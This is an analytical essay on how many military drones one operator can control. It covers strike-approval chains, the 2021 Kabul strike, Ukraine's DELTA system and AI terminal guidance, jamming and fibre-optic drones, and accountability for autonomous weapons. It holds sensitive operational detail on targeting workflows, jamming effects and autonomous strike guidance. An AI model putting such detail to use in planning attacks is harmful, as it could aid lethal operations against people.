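NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, in both function and location. A crew that knows exactly where a delivery van is but mistakes it for an ammunition carrier has met only the location requirement.

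Most of the checking happens in the target step. Staff check the location against a list of protected sites and the boundaries that keep attacks away from friendly troops. Planners estimate the harm to civilians. According to Defense Daily, they examine the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage. A legal adviser reviews the choice of target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander, or someone with the commander's authority, then decides. In a multinational force, a country may also have to agree before its drone can take part.

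The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) describes this step as potentially time-consuming because of the number of requirements, and encourages staff to begin it during the earlier steps. Suppose identification takes four minutes, the estimate of harm three, the legal review two and the commander's decision one. Together they take ten minutes if done one after another, but seven if planners prepare the estimate while the crew is still identifying the target. Working in parallel makes each strike quicker, but it doesn't raise the number of strikes that the slowest person can handle. A single planner who needs three minutes for each estimate still can't complete more than 20 an hour.

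The drone stays busy throughout. If the crew loses sight of the target, it has to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. Tracking continues until staff know the strike's effect. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise another attack.

Some attacks do not go through this chain. NATO has a separate category, combat engagement, for attacks made under existing rules when they are needed too urgently for either procedure.

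### Why more drones may not bring more strikes

Suppose 20 drones each find a target within the same ten minutes, and one approver needs three minutes per target. When the ten minutes are up, the approver has finished three targets and started on a fourth. A force with only four drones would have carried out the same three strikes. In general:

strikes approved = the smaller of targets found and (minutes available × number of approvers / minutes per approval)

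One person would need an hour to approve all 20 targets, and many of the targets could drive away in that time. To finish within ten minutes, the force would need seven approvers, since each can complete only three approvals in that time.

Adding approvers can make coordination harder, however. The Air Force recommends that one team in the operations centre ideally handle all dynamic targets, because separate teams may become isolated and share less information. Two teams might send drones to attack the same vehicle, or one might not know that the other had just cleared friendly troops to move through the area. Drones may also share their approvers with other aircraft. In a letter that Manes (2010) submitted to a US court, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same way as weapons fired by other aircraft.

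The approver limits the number of strikes but not the number of drones in the air, because the other 17 can still follow their targets or look for new ones. Whether one operator can manage them depends on how much attention the waiting takes. If the operator identifies a target in one minute and then watches it for three minutes while the approver decides, the interaction time is four minutes. For the third target in the queue, it would be ten minutes, one for identification and nine for waiting. If software can hold the camera on the target and warn of anyone approaching, the interaction time falls to about one minute, however long the queue is.

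The limit also matters only when targets are plentiful or approvals are slow. If each of the 20 drones found one target a day, approving all the strikes at three minutes each would take one hour in 24. Approvals of that length could therefore hold back an army in a major battle, but would hardly affect a force that watches a province for weeks and seldom fires.

### Three ways to approve a strike

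A commander who wants more strikes from the same staff can change what needs approval. Requiring a person to approve every target is the slowest arrangement.

Another way to ease the bottleneck is to approve a type of target in advance, within a particular area and period, and leave the crew to check that what it sees fits the description. The Air Force allows staff to pass the authority to attack to aircrews, along with the criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. NATO partly does this with a table that sets in advance who can approve a strike on each type of target and how much collateral damage is allowed. In NATO's example, the commander of one part of the force, such as the air component, can approve a strike on a threatening air-defence missile. An attack on a loaded Scud missile launcher needs the joint commander's approval, and an attack on national political leaders needs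 that of NATO's top commander in Europe.

The third arrangement is automatic action unless a person objects in time, as with the 30-second veto that Cummings and Mitchell tested in simulation.

A hypothetical example shows how these arrangements trade speed against error. Software on 20 drones proposes 20 targets in ten minutes, and two of the targets are mistakes. Once the drones have permission, they carry out the attacks by themselves. A full check takes three minutes and catches four in five mistakes. Under advance approval, the operator checks that a target fits the approved type, which takes one minute and catches half the mistakes. Under the veto, a supervisor has three minutes to object to each target.

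| Arrangement | Targets checked | Expected strikes | Expected mistaken strikes | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 3 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Advance approval of a type | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Attack unless a person objects | 3 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 9% |

An overloaded approver checks as many targets as an overloaded supervisor with a veto, and each leaves 17 unchecked. Those 17 wait if strikes need approval, but the drones attack them if the supervisor only has a veto.

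The arrangements also affect interaction time differently. When each target needs approval, the approver's time and any queue add to the operator's interaction time, unless software can keep watch during the wait. Advance approval removes that wait but makes the operator responsible for the last check. Under a veto, interaction time can fall almost to zero, since an attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. A fan-out formula using that figure would give a very large number of drones per operator, but checking each target properly would take as long as before.

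More accurate software would strengthen the case for a veto. If only one proposal in 100 were wrong, fewer than 1% of the strikes in the last row would be mistakes. Delay can also lead to deaths, and the Air Force tells commanders to weigh the danger of a hurried attack against the harm an enemy may do if the chance to strike is missed. There is usually time for a three-minute review when the target is a parked car, but not when it is an incoming missile.

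Advance approval can lead every crew to make the same mistake, a weakness the table leaves out. If a commander approves attacks on trucks using a certain road at night, and refugees start using the same road, every crew may attack them. Limiting the approval to a short period and a small area reduces the damage, but someone then has to renew it more often.

### The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021

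During the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a strike cell in Qatar had mistaken Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed him as he drove around the city. The surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021).

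Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official investigation and found no violation of the law of war. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him as blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, analysts wrongly concluded that a package in the car contained explosives, according to US Central Command documents described by Truthout.

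The layers of checking exist so that one person can catch another's mistake. If three people each miss one mistaken target in five, and they judge independently, all three will miss only one in 125. But if the second and third assume the first was right, all three may still miss close to one in five. A team can complete every check and still be wrong about who is in the car. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, said that all the criteria for an attack had been met, Good Morning America reported.

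The last chance to stop the attack came two minutes before launch, when the video showed a child in the compound. CBS News reports that nobody noticed at the time. Said acknowledged that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours. An operator watching several aircraft would have been even less likely to see the child, which is a good reason to have at least one person watch only one video feed before a strike.

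Damage assessment worked faster than the earlier checks. According to Truthout, analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours they had concluded that at least three children had died. Yet Central Command said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, according to Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. An assessment can prevent the next mistake only if the people who approve strikes learn of it and act on it.

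According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved in the strike. The strike would still have needed nearly all of those 22 people even if the drone's crew had also been flying three other aircraft.

Said warned against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out under time pressure and a serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues, however, that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. A single strike can't show how often the checks fail, but confirmation bias is not unique to the Kabul strike.

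### Long and short chains

Limits on expected civilian deaths have also restricted the airstrikes that some US commanders in the field could approve, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the limits because they force officials to discuss, before a campaign begins, how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

However, US strikes have not always gone through long or careful approval chains. The New York Times reported that a secret US strike cell called Talon Anvil carried out a significant part of the air war against Islamic State in Syria. People who worked with it said it often sidestepped the procedures meant to protect civilians.

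Ukrainian units generally have a shorter path from sighting to attack. Many of them use DELTA, an online system in which soldiers share what they see on a common map. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* that 200,000 troops use it. Andreasen (2026) describes in *Borrow What Works* how DELTA leads to a strike, based partly on what he saw while working with a military assistance group for Ukraine.

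An operator has 30 live video feeds on a screen. Software called Avengers marks a probable vehicle in one of them. A person reviews the image, classifies the vehicle and adds it to the shared map with its coordinates, the time and the source. Any unit with access to the map can see the vehicle, and a crew other than the one that found it may attack. The local commander has already delegated the authority to act, so nobody has to ask higher command for approval. This is close to advance approval, although a person still checks what the software has found.

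Andreasen contrasts this with the usual US Army process. A report goes up to an intelligence section, which validates it. A headquarters then decides its priority, another cell chooses a weapon, and the order travels back down. Each handover takes time and may lose information. Andreasen wants the US Army to adopt the Ukrainian approach, but he does not compare error rates. Ukraine's 427th Separate Regiment “Rarog”, a drone unit, puts the time from detection to destruction at a few minutes in *Operators from the Unmanned Systems Forces paralyzed enemy logistics*, but the regiment is advertising its own success.

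The scale of the fighting makes long approvals impractical. Ukrainian soldiers logged more than 6,600 drone hits a day in DELTA in June 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026). At three minutes each, approving that many strikes would take 330 hours a day, or about 14 approvers on duty around the clock. If each target took one person eight hours, as long as the surveillance in Kabul, it would take 2,200 people on duty at once. Both totals are too low because the count excludes attacks that missed. The 14 approvers would also have to cover a long front and handle busy periods, so the real number would be several times higher.

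The two kinds of war also carry different risks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that commanders may accept more danger to civilians in a major campaign, for example to stop weapons of mass destruction, while a limited operation may need slower and more detailed coordination. Avengers mainly detects vehicles and military equipment. An armoured vehicle near the front is easier to identify than one man in an ordinary car in a large city, so a short approval chain that works well at the front could be reckless in the city.

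### Software that sends targets to crews

Other Ukrainian software helps after somebody has chosen a target. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*, describes a tablet app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews in real time, without radio. Near Pokrovsk, crews, analysts and operators from several branches of the armed forces work together in a coordination centre. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Drone Coordination Center Strengthens Defense of Pokrovsk* (2026) credits this joint work with faster detection and more accurate strikes.

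A dispatcher who needed 30 seconds per target could assign all 20 targets in the earlier example within ten minutes. The app would let one dispatcher direct more crews, and perhaps increase the number of strikes. But if each of the 20 drones still had its own pilot, the operator ratio would remain at one drone per pilot.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that slow strike approval is not the main reason operators control so few drones. Most Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones fly one at a time because they steer by hand, even when strike authority has been delegated to them. This evidence is rough because Ukrainian crews also face heavy jamming, which may limit how many drones each pilot can fly.

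Germany may provide a cleaner comparison. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany plans to adapt DELTA for its own forces. German commanders could then use much of the same software as Ukrainian commanders while keeping their own rules on who approves a strike. If German approvals took much longer than Ukrainian ones for similar targets, the rules would be a more likely cause than the technology.

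### Flights that need no strike approval

Surveillance and cargo flights release no weapons, so a queue for strike approval can't explain why one person flies so few of those aircraft. An armed Reaper on a surveillance mission is a partial exception, because troops may suddenly ask its crew to attack. But a crew watching several Reapers could then hand that one to a dedicated crew, as General Atomics proposes.

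Strike approval doesn't always prevent one pilot from controlling several drones, even on armed flights. The Ukrainian unit that assigns five bombers to one pilot carries out strikes on every raid. If commanders choose the targets before launch, they can approve the strikes then too, so the pilot only has to confirm each target and line up the attack. Approval is most likely to limit the number of drones per pilot when crews search for targets in flight and must keep watching each one until a commander answers.

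## Electronic warfare and unreliable links

An operator can help a drone only while a link connects them. Most military drones receive commands and send back video by radio, and many use satellite signals to find their position. Enemies use electronic warfare to jam, deceive or locate these radio links and satellite navigation. The experiments that produced high fan-outs included almost no electronic warfare, so jamming might explain why crews at the front control fewer drones than researchers predicted.

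### How jamming changes the formula

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can no longer pick out the operator's commands, or the operator loses the video feed. Signals that imitate those of navigation satellites make the drone calculate the wrong position, and it may fly off course while the operator's map shows it on course.

Both kinds of attack shorten neglect time, because an operator who can't trust the map must often check the drone's position against landmarks in the video. Interaction time also grows, because some commands don't get through and the operator has to repeat them. If half of all attempts succeed, the operator needs two attempts on average, which doubles the time.

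The fan-out formula estimates how many drones one operator can control. It divides neglect time (how long a drone can fly alone) by interaction time (how long the operator must then attend to it) and adds one. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can control ten. If jamming cuts neglect time to two minutes and doubles interaction time to two minutes, the operator can control only two.

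| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| Interventions take longer | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 5.5 |
| Drones need help sooner | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3 |
| Both | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |

In this example, the shorter neglect time reduces the number of vehicles an operator can control more than the longer interventions do. A better control screen would therefore recover only part of the loss.

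If a jammer blocks every command, the operator can't intervene, even with time to spare, and the drone may crash. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an operator's attention always brings a drone back to an acceptable level of performance.

A jammer can also affect every drone in an area at once. If ten drones need one operator's help at the same time and each takes two minutes, the last one waits 18 minutes. Accidental failures can also affect many drones at once, as the network failures at Fort Campbell did.

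### Radio channels and replacement drones

A drone that needs little attention may still need a radio channel for its video. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes his six months with a Ukrainian attack-drone team. In busy sectors, up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one. A strike otherwise took about 15 minutes from request to impact, so a wait that long could triple the time.

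If 12 teams share four frequencies, only four drones can fly at once, no matter how many each pilot could handle. One skilled pilot might control all four, which would reduce the number of pilots needed but would not put more drones in the air. The airwaves can be very crowded. According to razomua.media's *Up to 2,000 Drones in Donetsk Region*, the National Guard's equipment detected 1,800 to 2,000 radio-controlled drones at once in a single corps's area.

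Drones that report only their positions need much less radio capacity than drones that send live video. An operator can therefore supervise more of them over the same link, as long as nobody has to identify a target from video.

Losses reduce fan-out in another way, because somebody has to launch replacements. If the operator does this, each drone takes up time for launching as well as for supervision:

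fan-out = 1 / (share of time spent supervising one drone + launch time / average time until a drone is lost)

Without jamming, the drone in the earlier example takes up a tenth of the operator's time. If a launch takes one minute and drones last 20 minutes on average, launching adds another twentieth, and fan-out falls from ten to 6.7. If drones last only five minutes, fan-out falls to 3.3. When jamming also shortens neglect time and lengthens interaction time as in the table, fan-out is 1.4, so the operator can manage only one drone. A separate launch crew would relieve the operator, but its members would count towards the staffing ratio.

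The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine consumed an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

### How often attack drones hit their targets

Jajcay kept statistics on his own team's flights in 2024 and 2025. They are unusually useful because he separated the causes of failure.

| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
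| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Friendly jamming brought the drone down without warning | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Other failures, such as crashes and dead batteries | about 10% or less |

Enemy jamming caused more than half of the failures. Without the flights it brought down, the success rate would have been 62%. But the log doesn't show the full effect of jamming, because the team declined some missions it knew would fail. Counting declined missions as failures lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team turned down roughly a third to a half of all requests. The team refused some of these because of weather or faulty equipment.

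Commanders give figures similar to those in Jajcay's log, which covers only one team and might not be typical. Yurii Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone regiment, says in Ukrinform's *Ukraine to have more fiber-optic drones by summer-end* that radio-controlled attack drones usually succeed 30% of the time. He says the rate reaches 60% to 70% where jamming is moderate, close to the 62% from Jajcay's log. Robert Brovdi, who commanded another drone regiment, gives 20% to 40% for both armies in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. His regiment counted only recorded strikes on the target as successes, so it may have missed some hits.

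National totals allow a rough check. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. Dividing this by the about 2.4 million drones used up gives 34%. This isn't a true hit rate, because a bomber can strike many times and the drone total probably includes unarmed drones.

The rate may have improved since then. In Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026), the National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote in November that the frequency of hits had doubled that year. But more flights could explain some of that increase.

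A low hit rate alone doesn't prove that jamming cut a pilot's link. Russia's Shahed attack drones mostly fly assigned routes without a pilot, and air defences shoot many of them down. Between April and December 2025, their monthly hit rate ranged from 19.5% to 32.3% of strike drones launched, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*.

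For a pilot who flies one drone at a time, jamming mainly reduces the number of hits per hour. If each flight takes 15 minutes, a 30% success rate gives one hit every 50 minutes on average, and a 62% rate gives one every 24. The pilot still controls one drone at a time in both cases.

### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic drones offer a way to test the jamming explanation. The drone unreels a thin cable as it flies, and commands and video travel along the cable instead of by radio. Jammers can't affect this link, which needs no radio channel and gives off no radio signal that the enemy could use to find the crew. If jamming were the main reason attack-drone pilots fly one drone at a time, pilots who switched to cable should have started flying several.

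Ukraine's National Guard has largely made that switch. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September 2026 that 70% of the drones the Guard uses are fibre-optic, up from about 20%. In May 2025, the commander of a drone battalion in the Guard's Azov brigade put the share in his unit at less than 5%. He told Altman (2025), in *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*, that good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months.

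Supply has since grown quickly. Ukraine's Defence Ministry delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 it had delivered more than 92% as many again, according to *Defense Ministry updates fiber-optic drone procurement*.

The cable seems to help drones reach their targets. In an interview, the Azov commander estimated the chance at 50% or more, compared with as little as 30% for radio-controlled drones. But crews may use the two types against different targets.

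Pilots still usually fly one fibre-optic drone at a time, because they have to steer it. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* describes a model with 20 kilometres of cable that cruises at 60 kilometres an hour. Steering it by hand to the end of the cable takes 20 minutes of a possible 21-minute flight, so fan-out is about one even with a perfect link.

The cable also creates work because it can snag on obstacles. Jajcay writes that doubling back or circling a target risks tangling it. He had not flown a fiber-optic drone himself, but several pilots he spoke to resisted using them. Crews have also had to carry three to five control systems from different manufacturers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. Ukraine has introduced a universal control station to replace them.

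Because of this extra work, the switch to cable doesn't isolate the effect of jamming. It shows that removing jamming isn't enough to let a pilot fly several drones by hand, but not how many drones a pilot could manage with good automation and no jamming.

The Hydra ground station, made by the Ukrainian company 3DTech, is an exception to the rule of one cable per pilot. It controls up to five fibre-optic drones. dev.ua's *Ukrainian deftech company has developed a solution* reports that three pilots can use it at the same time and switch between drones, which is at most about 1.7 drones per pilot when all three are working. 3DTech says that military units already use Hydra and that the company is testing remote control through Starlink satellites, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні*.

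One pilot could look after all five drones if most of them were waiting on the ground. A fibre-optic drone can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, and Hydra's drones can stand by for more than six hours. Neglect time is very long until a vehicle appears. If several vehicles arrive together, a pilot who steers by hand can attack with only one drone at a time.

Militär Aktuell's *Russia develops fiber optic controlled drone swarm technology* describes a system proposed by Russian developers in which one operator, helped by AI, would control six to twelve cable-guided drones launched from a truck. The AI would have to do most of the steering, since the cable only keeps the link open.

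### Guidance that works without a link

Onboard software can make a drone less dependent on its operator. Navigation software can estimate the drone's position without satellites, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target in the video when the drone is near it, and the software then steers towards the target even if the link fails.

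Terminal guidance and onboard navigation can both restore some of the neglect time that jamming takes away, but onboard navigation can restore far more. If terminal guidance handles only the last 30 seconds of a ten-minute attack flight, the pilot is still busy for nine and a half minutes, and fan-out rises from 1 to 1.05. If onboard navigation also flies the route, and the pilot spends a minute and a half choosing the target, fan-out rises to 6.7. Terminal guidance alone can greatly improve a pilot's chance of hitting a target without letting that pilot control a second drone.

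Because their drones navigate automatically, some Ukrainian crews are already much less affected by radio jamming along the route. They include the bomber pilots of Lasar's Group, who connect to their drones only near the target, and the operators of group-controlled cargo drones.

### DARPA's trials without communications

DARPA tested a more ambitious version in a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). At the time, an aircraft that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission. CODE's software let aircraft share information and change their plans together.

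DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona. A human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The testers then cut off the aircraft's communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. The aircraft, facing simulated air defences, continued to search for and engage targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly.

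The CODE programme held its final demonstration in February 2019 with six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reports that the group completed its objectives even when communications and satellite navigation were unavailable. The programme's manager said that field procedures at the time required at least one operator per aircraft, whereas one operator could command several with CODE.

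These trials are good evidence that a lost link need not end a mission, but weaker evidence about how many aircraft one person can supervise. DARPA mentions a mission team in the operations centre but does not give its size, and most of the aircraft in the largest tests were virtual. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and slower aircraft usually have longer neglect times.

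Software can restore neglect time, and an aircraft may do well alone for half an hour, but the commander can't supervise it or correct a mistake while the link is down. Nobody can approve an attack on a newly discovered target either, so the force has to approve that type of target in advance, let the software decide, or give up the attack.

### Combat in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has since used guidance software against real jamming. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones (Breaking Defense, March 2025). A fourfold improvement is possible only if the remotely controlled drones hit at most 25% of the time. Bondar also estimated that Ukraine wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%.

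CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack, launched from about 20 kilometres away. The link was unreliable, but the software kept its lock on a vehicle and the drone dived at it. Other drones then confirmed the hit.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that by July 2026 AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. The technology spread through small attack drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Axe makes a good case that Jajcay's 31% loss rate is out of date for drones with this software.

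Other accounts suggest that crews still depend heavily on their links. A Ukrainian drone trainer told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, that many Russian jammers could cover almost all frequencies. His unit studies lost flights and tells pilots which frequencies still work, so jamming also creates work beyond flying the drones. In September 2026, Fedorenko warned that a significant number of strike crews could lose their effectiveness if Ukraine didn't work on a replacement for Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

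The combat evidence is also more about hits than about how many drones each pilot controls. Terminal guidance can double a pilot's hits, but the pilot still flies one drone at a time. Russian troops may have tested software in combat that lets one operator switch between several attack drones while the others cruise, which would raise the operator ratio. The Institute for the Study of War attributes this claim to a source in the Russian defence industry, who made it to Russian state media and had an interest in promoting the technology.

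### Aircraft that nobody jammed

The main objection to treating jamming as a general cause comes from Predators and Reapers. They flew for years over Afghanistan and Iraq, where their enemies had little ability to jam them, yet most had two people controlling each aircraft.

In 2009 the US Air Force still planned to have each pilot control several aircraft, which is evidence against the idea that fear of jamming in a future war made it cautious. Chases, emergencies and strikes can also overload a pilot even when the link works perfectly.

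Jamming is a much better explanation for what happens in Ukraine. It brings down drones, fills pilots' time with repeated attempts, and makes it risky to leave a drone unattended unless it can navigate by itself. Even without jamming, pilots of small attack drones there would mostly fly one at a time, because they steer by hand.

Jamming probably affects the number of drones per pilot most where automation is good enough for one pilot to manage several but still relies on radio or satellites. Lasar's Group could provide a test. If its pilots handled five bombers under light jamming but only two under heavy jamming, with the same aircraft and similar targets, jamming would account for the difference.

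## Institutional caution and responsibility for killing

The US Air Force kept a full crew at the controls of each Reaper over Afghanistan, even during quiet flight, and jamming can't explain why. One possible reason is institutional caution, meaning that a force could safely assign more vehicles to each operator but doesn't. Another is the worry that giving each operator more vehicles would leave nobody properly accountable for a death. People often treat these as the same problem, but they have different remedies. Trials and better incentives could cure excessive caution, but they wouldn't help if the problem is that one person can't answer for so many killings.

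### Why a force might be too cautious

Proving that shared control is safe takes a lot of flying. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no accidents happen in n hours, the true accident rate is below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. An air force would therefore need to fly 300,000 hours without a loss to show that the loss rate under shared control is below one aircraft per 100,000 hours. The trial in December 2023, in which one crew flew three Reapers for half an hour, totaled 1.5 flight hours, which on its own can't rule out a rate of almost two losses an hour.

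Only regular use could supply that much evidence, so an air force that requires proof before allowing regular use may never get it. Sixty orbits produce about 525,000 flight hours a year. If a tenth of those hours had been flown under shared control, the Air Force would still have needed almost six years to collect the evidence.

Some of the difference between the Air Force and the experimenters may also be ordinary prudence about expensive equipment. The Air Force's 2009 plan would have saved 320 pilots across fifty orbits. If a pilot costs $300,000 a year and an aircraft $30 million, the plan would save $96 million a year, but four extra crashes a year would more than cancel the saving. The robots that the Raytheon team used at Fort Campbell cost less than $4,000 each, so $96 million would replace 24,000 of them.

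A shortage of pilots makes it harder to train them for a system that would relieve the shortage, because a pilot who spends a month learning to fly several aircraft at once is off the roster for that month. The Air Force could not fill its existing instructor posts, so it had little capacity for this training.

The effect of pilot culture is harder to assess. In 2007, Cummings and colleagues complained about organisations that insisted on a human "flying" a drone that could fly itself. The US Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, and enlisted soldiers fly it instead of officers trained as pilots. Yet like the Air Force's drones, it normally has two people at the controls, one for the aircraft and one for its sensors. Culture may have affected who flew the Air Force's drones and how they landed, but the Army settled on the same ratio despite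 its different culture.

Budgets can also discourage change. Congress funds equipment and military pay through separate accounts, so an office that buys a better control station pays for it while the savings appear in another budget. In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon was underusing autonomy. It blamed the rush to send drones to war, poor design, and weak coordination of research between the services. It also found that commanders and operators did not trust autonomous functions to work as intended in every situation.

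The board's findings are good evidence of institutional obstacles, but they don't show how many more aircraft each crew could have flown. Some of the distrust may have been sensible, since the board found much of the automation inadequate.

### Telling caution from a justified safety margin

A justified margin should vary with the risk, so it should be smaller in transit than over a battle and should shrink when the equipment improves. Predator pilots thought they could manage more than one aircraft in transit, so a rule that requires a full crew even then looks too cautious. But sharing pilots only in transit would have reduced the number needed by about 5%, and the Air Force may have decided that such a small saving did not justify the new equipment and extra handovers.

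A margin is also more likely to be justified if the force can say what would change it, such as a specific accident rate or share of time in overload. Excessive caution is more likely when officers are blamed for accidents but not for waste. An officer can expect an investigation after approving shared control and losing an aircraft, but not for keeping more pilots than necessary.

Ukraine provides a test of whether caution is the main reason for low ratios, because it is short of soldiers and has good reason not to waste pilots. If caution were the main reason, Ukrainian units should have raised their ratios for most kinds of drone. They have done so mainly where software flies the route, and not for small attack drones that pilots steer by hand. The shortage of people seems to have raised ratios mainly where automation allowed it.

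This result suggests that the US Air Force, whose aircraft also fly their own routes, could have gone further, but it doesn't prove that the Air Force was wrong. Ukrainian drones are much cheaper than Reapers, and many fly over a front line that most civilians have fled. An army fighting for its country's survival can reasonably accept accidents that would be hard to justify on a surveillance flight over a distant town. A better test would compare accident rates for the same aircraft under both arrangements, with similar missions and equally experienced crews.

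### The argument from accountability

Even if one pilot could safely fly ten armed drones, it might be wrong to let that pilot decide whom all ten should kill. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone must answer for every decision to kill.
2. People can answer for a decision only if they knew enough about it and could have decided otherwise.
3. Gaining that knowledge and exercising that control take attention.
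4. Everyone's attention is limited.

One person can therefore answer for only a limited number of lethal decisions in a given time. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots relies on a strong form of the premise about knowledge and control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at UN talks in March, it says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

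The conclusion limits decisions, not drones. If each lethal decision takes a certain number of minutes, then:

most drones per person = 60 / (minutes per decision × lethal decisions per drone per hour)

If a decision takes three minutes and each drone attacks every 15 minutes, one person can answer for five drones. If each drone instead watches a border and attacks once in 50 hours, the limit is 1,000. Cargo drones don't attack, so this constraint doesn't limit their number. These figures are upper limits because they assume that two drones never need a decision at the same moment.

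Someone other than the drone's operator can be accountable for a strike. For example, one operator could direct 20 attack drones while four officers each made the lethal decisions for five of them. The unit would then need more people to maintain accountability, but the number of drones per operator wouldn't fall.

### A barrage, a cruise missile and a salvo

An artillery commander who orders 60 shells fired at a trench makes one decision. Armies hold the commander responsible even though the gunners usually can't see the target and nobody can call back a shell in flight. The premises can therefore reasonably be read as requiring someone to answer for the decision to attack and to control the order, but not every shell. Checking the trench and its surroundings takes about as long for 60 shells as for ten.

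Planners may have weeks to study a cruise missile's target, so they can spread the work out despite their limited attention. But their knowledge may be out of date by the time the missile arrives. If a bus stops beside the target during an hour-long flight, the commander is responsible for having accepted that risk, not for failing to see the bus.

A commander who aims a salvo of 100 drones at one airfield makes one decision, as with a barrage, but if the drones are aimed at 100 separate places, someone has to check 100 targets before launch. The case is harder if the drones pick their own targets on arrival, because the commander has chosen a type of target, an area and a time, but no person has decided to attack the particular truck that a drone hits.

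| Weapon | Lethal decisions by people | What increases the work of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery barrage | One per barrage | More places under fire |
| Cruise missiles | One per target | More targets |
| Salvo at fixed positions | One per target | More targets |
| Salvo that picks its own targets | One launch order, which may not be enough | More kinds of object that the drones could mistake for a target |

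In the last case, the premise that someone must answer for every decision to kill can be read in two ways. If the launch order is the only lethal decision, the commander answers for everything that follows. If each choice of a truck is also a lethal decision, no person made that decision, and perhaps nobody can answer for it.

### Whether a commander can answer for the whole attack

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have always answered for attacks whose details they did not control. This reply is convincing when the commander can roughly foresee what the weapons will do. If tests show that 2% of a drone's attacks hit the wrong target, a commander who allows 100 attacks should expect about two mistakes and can weigh them against the value of the attacks, much as an artillery officer allows for stray shells. But if the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the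 commander is accepting anywhere from one to 20 mistakes and hardly knows what he or she has authorised.

Limiting the number of attacks makes this uncertainty more tolerable. With a limit of ten, the same range of error rates gives between 0.1 and two expected mistakes. In the December 2025 draft of its *Rolling text*, a UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, asks states to restrict a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The draft doesn't restrict the number of drones per operator, which fits the conclusion of the accountability argument.

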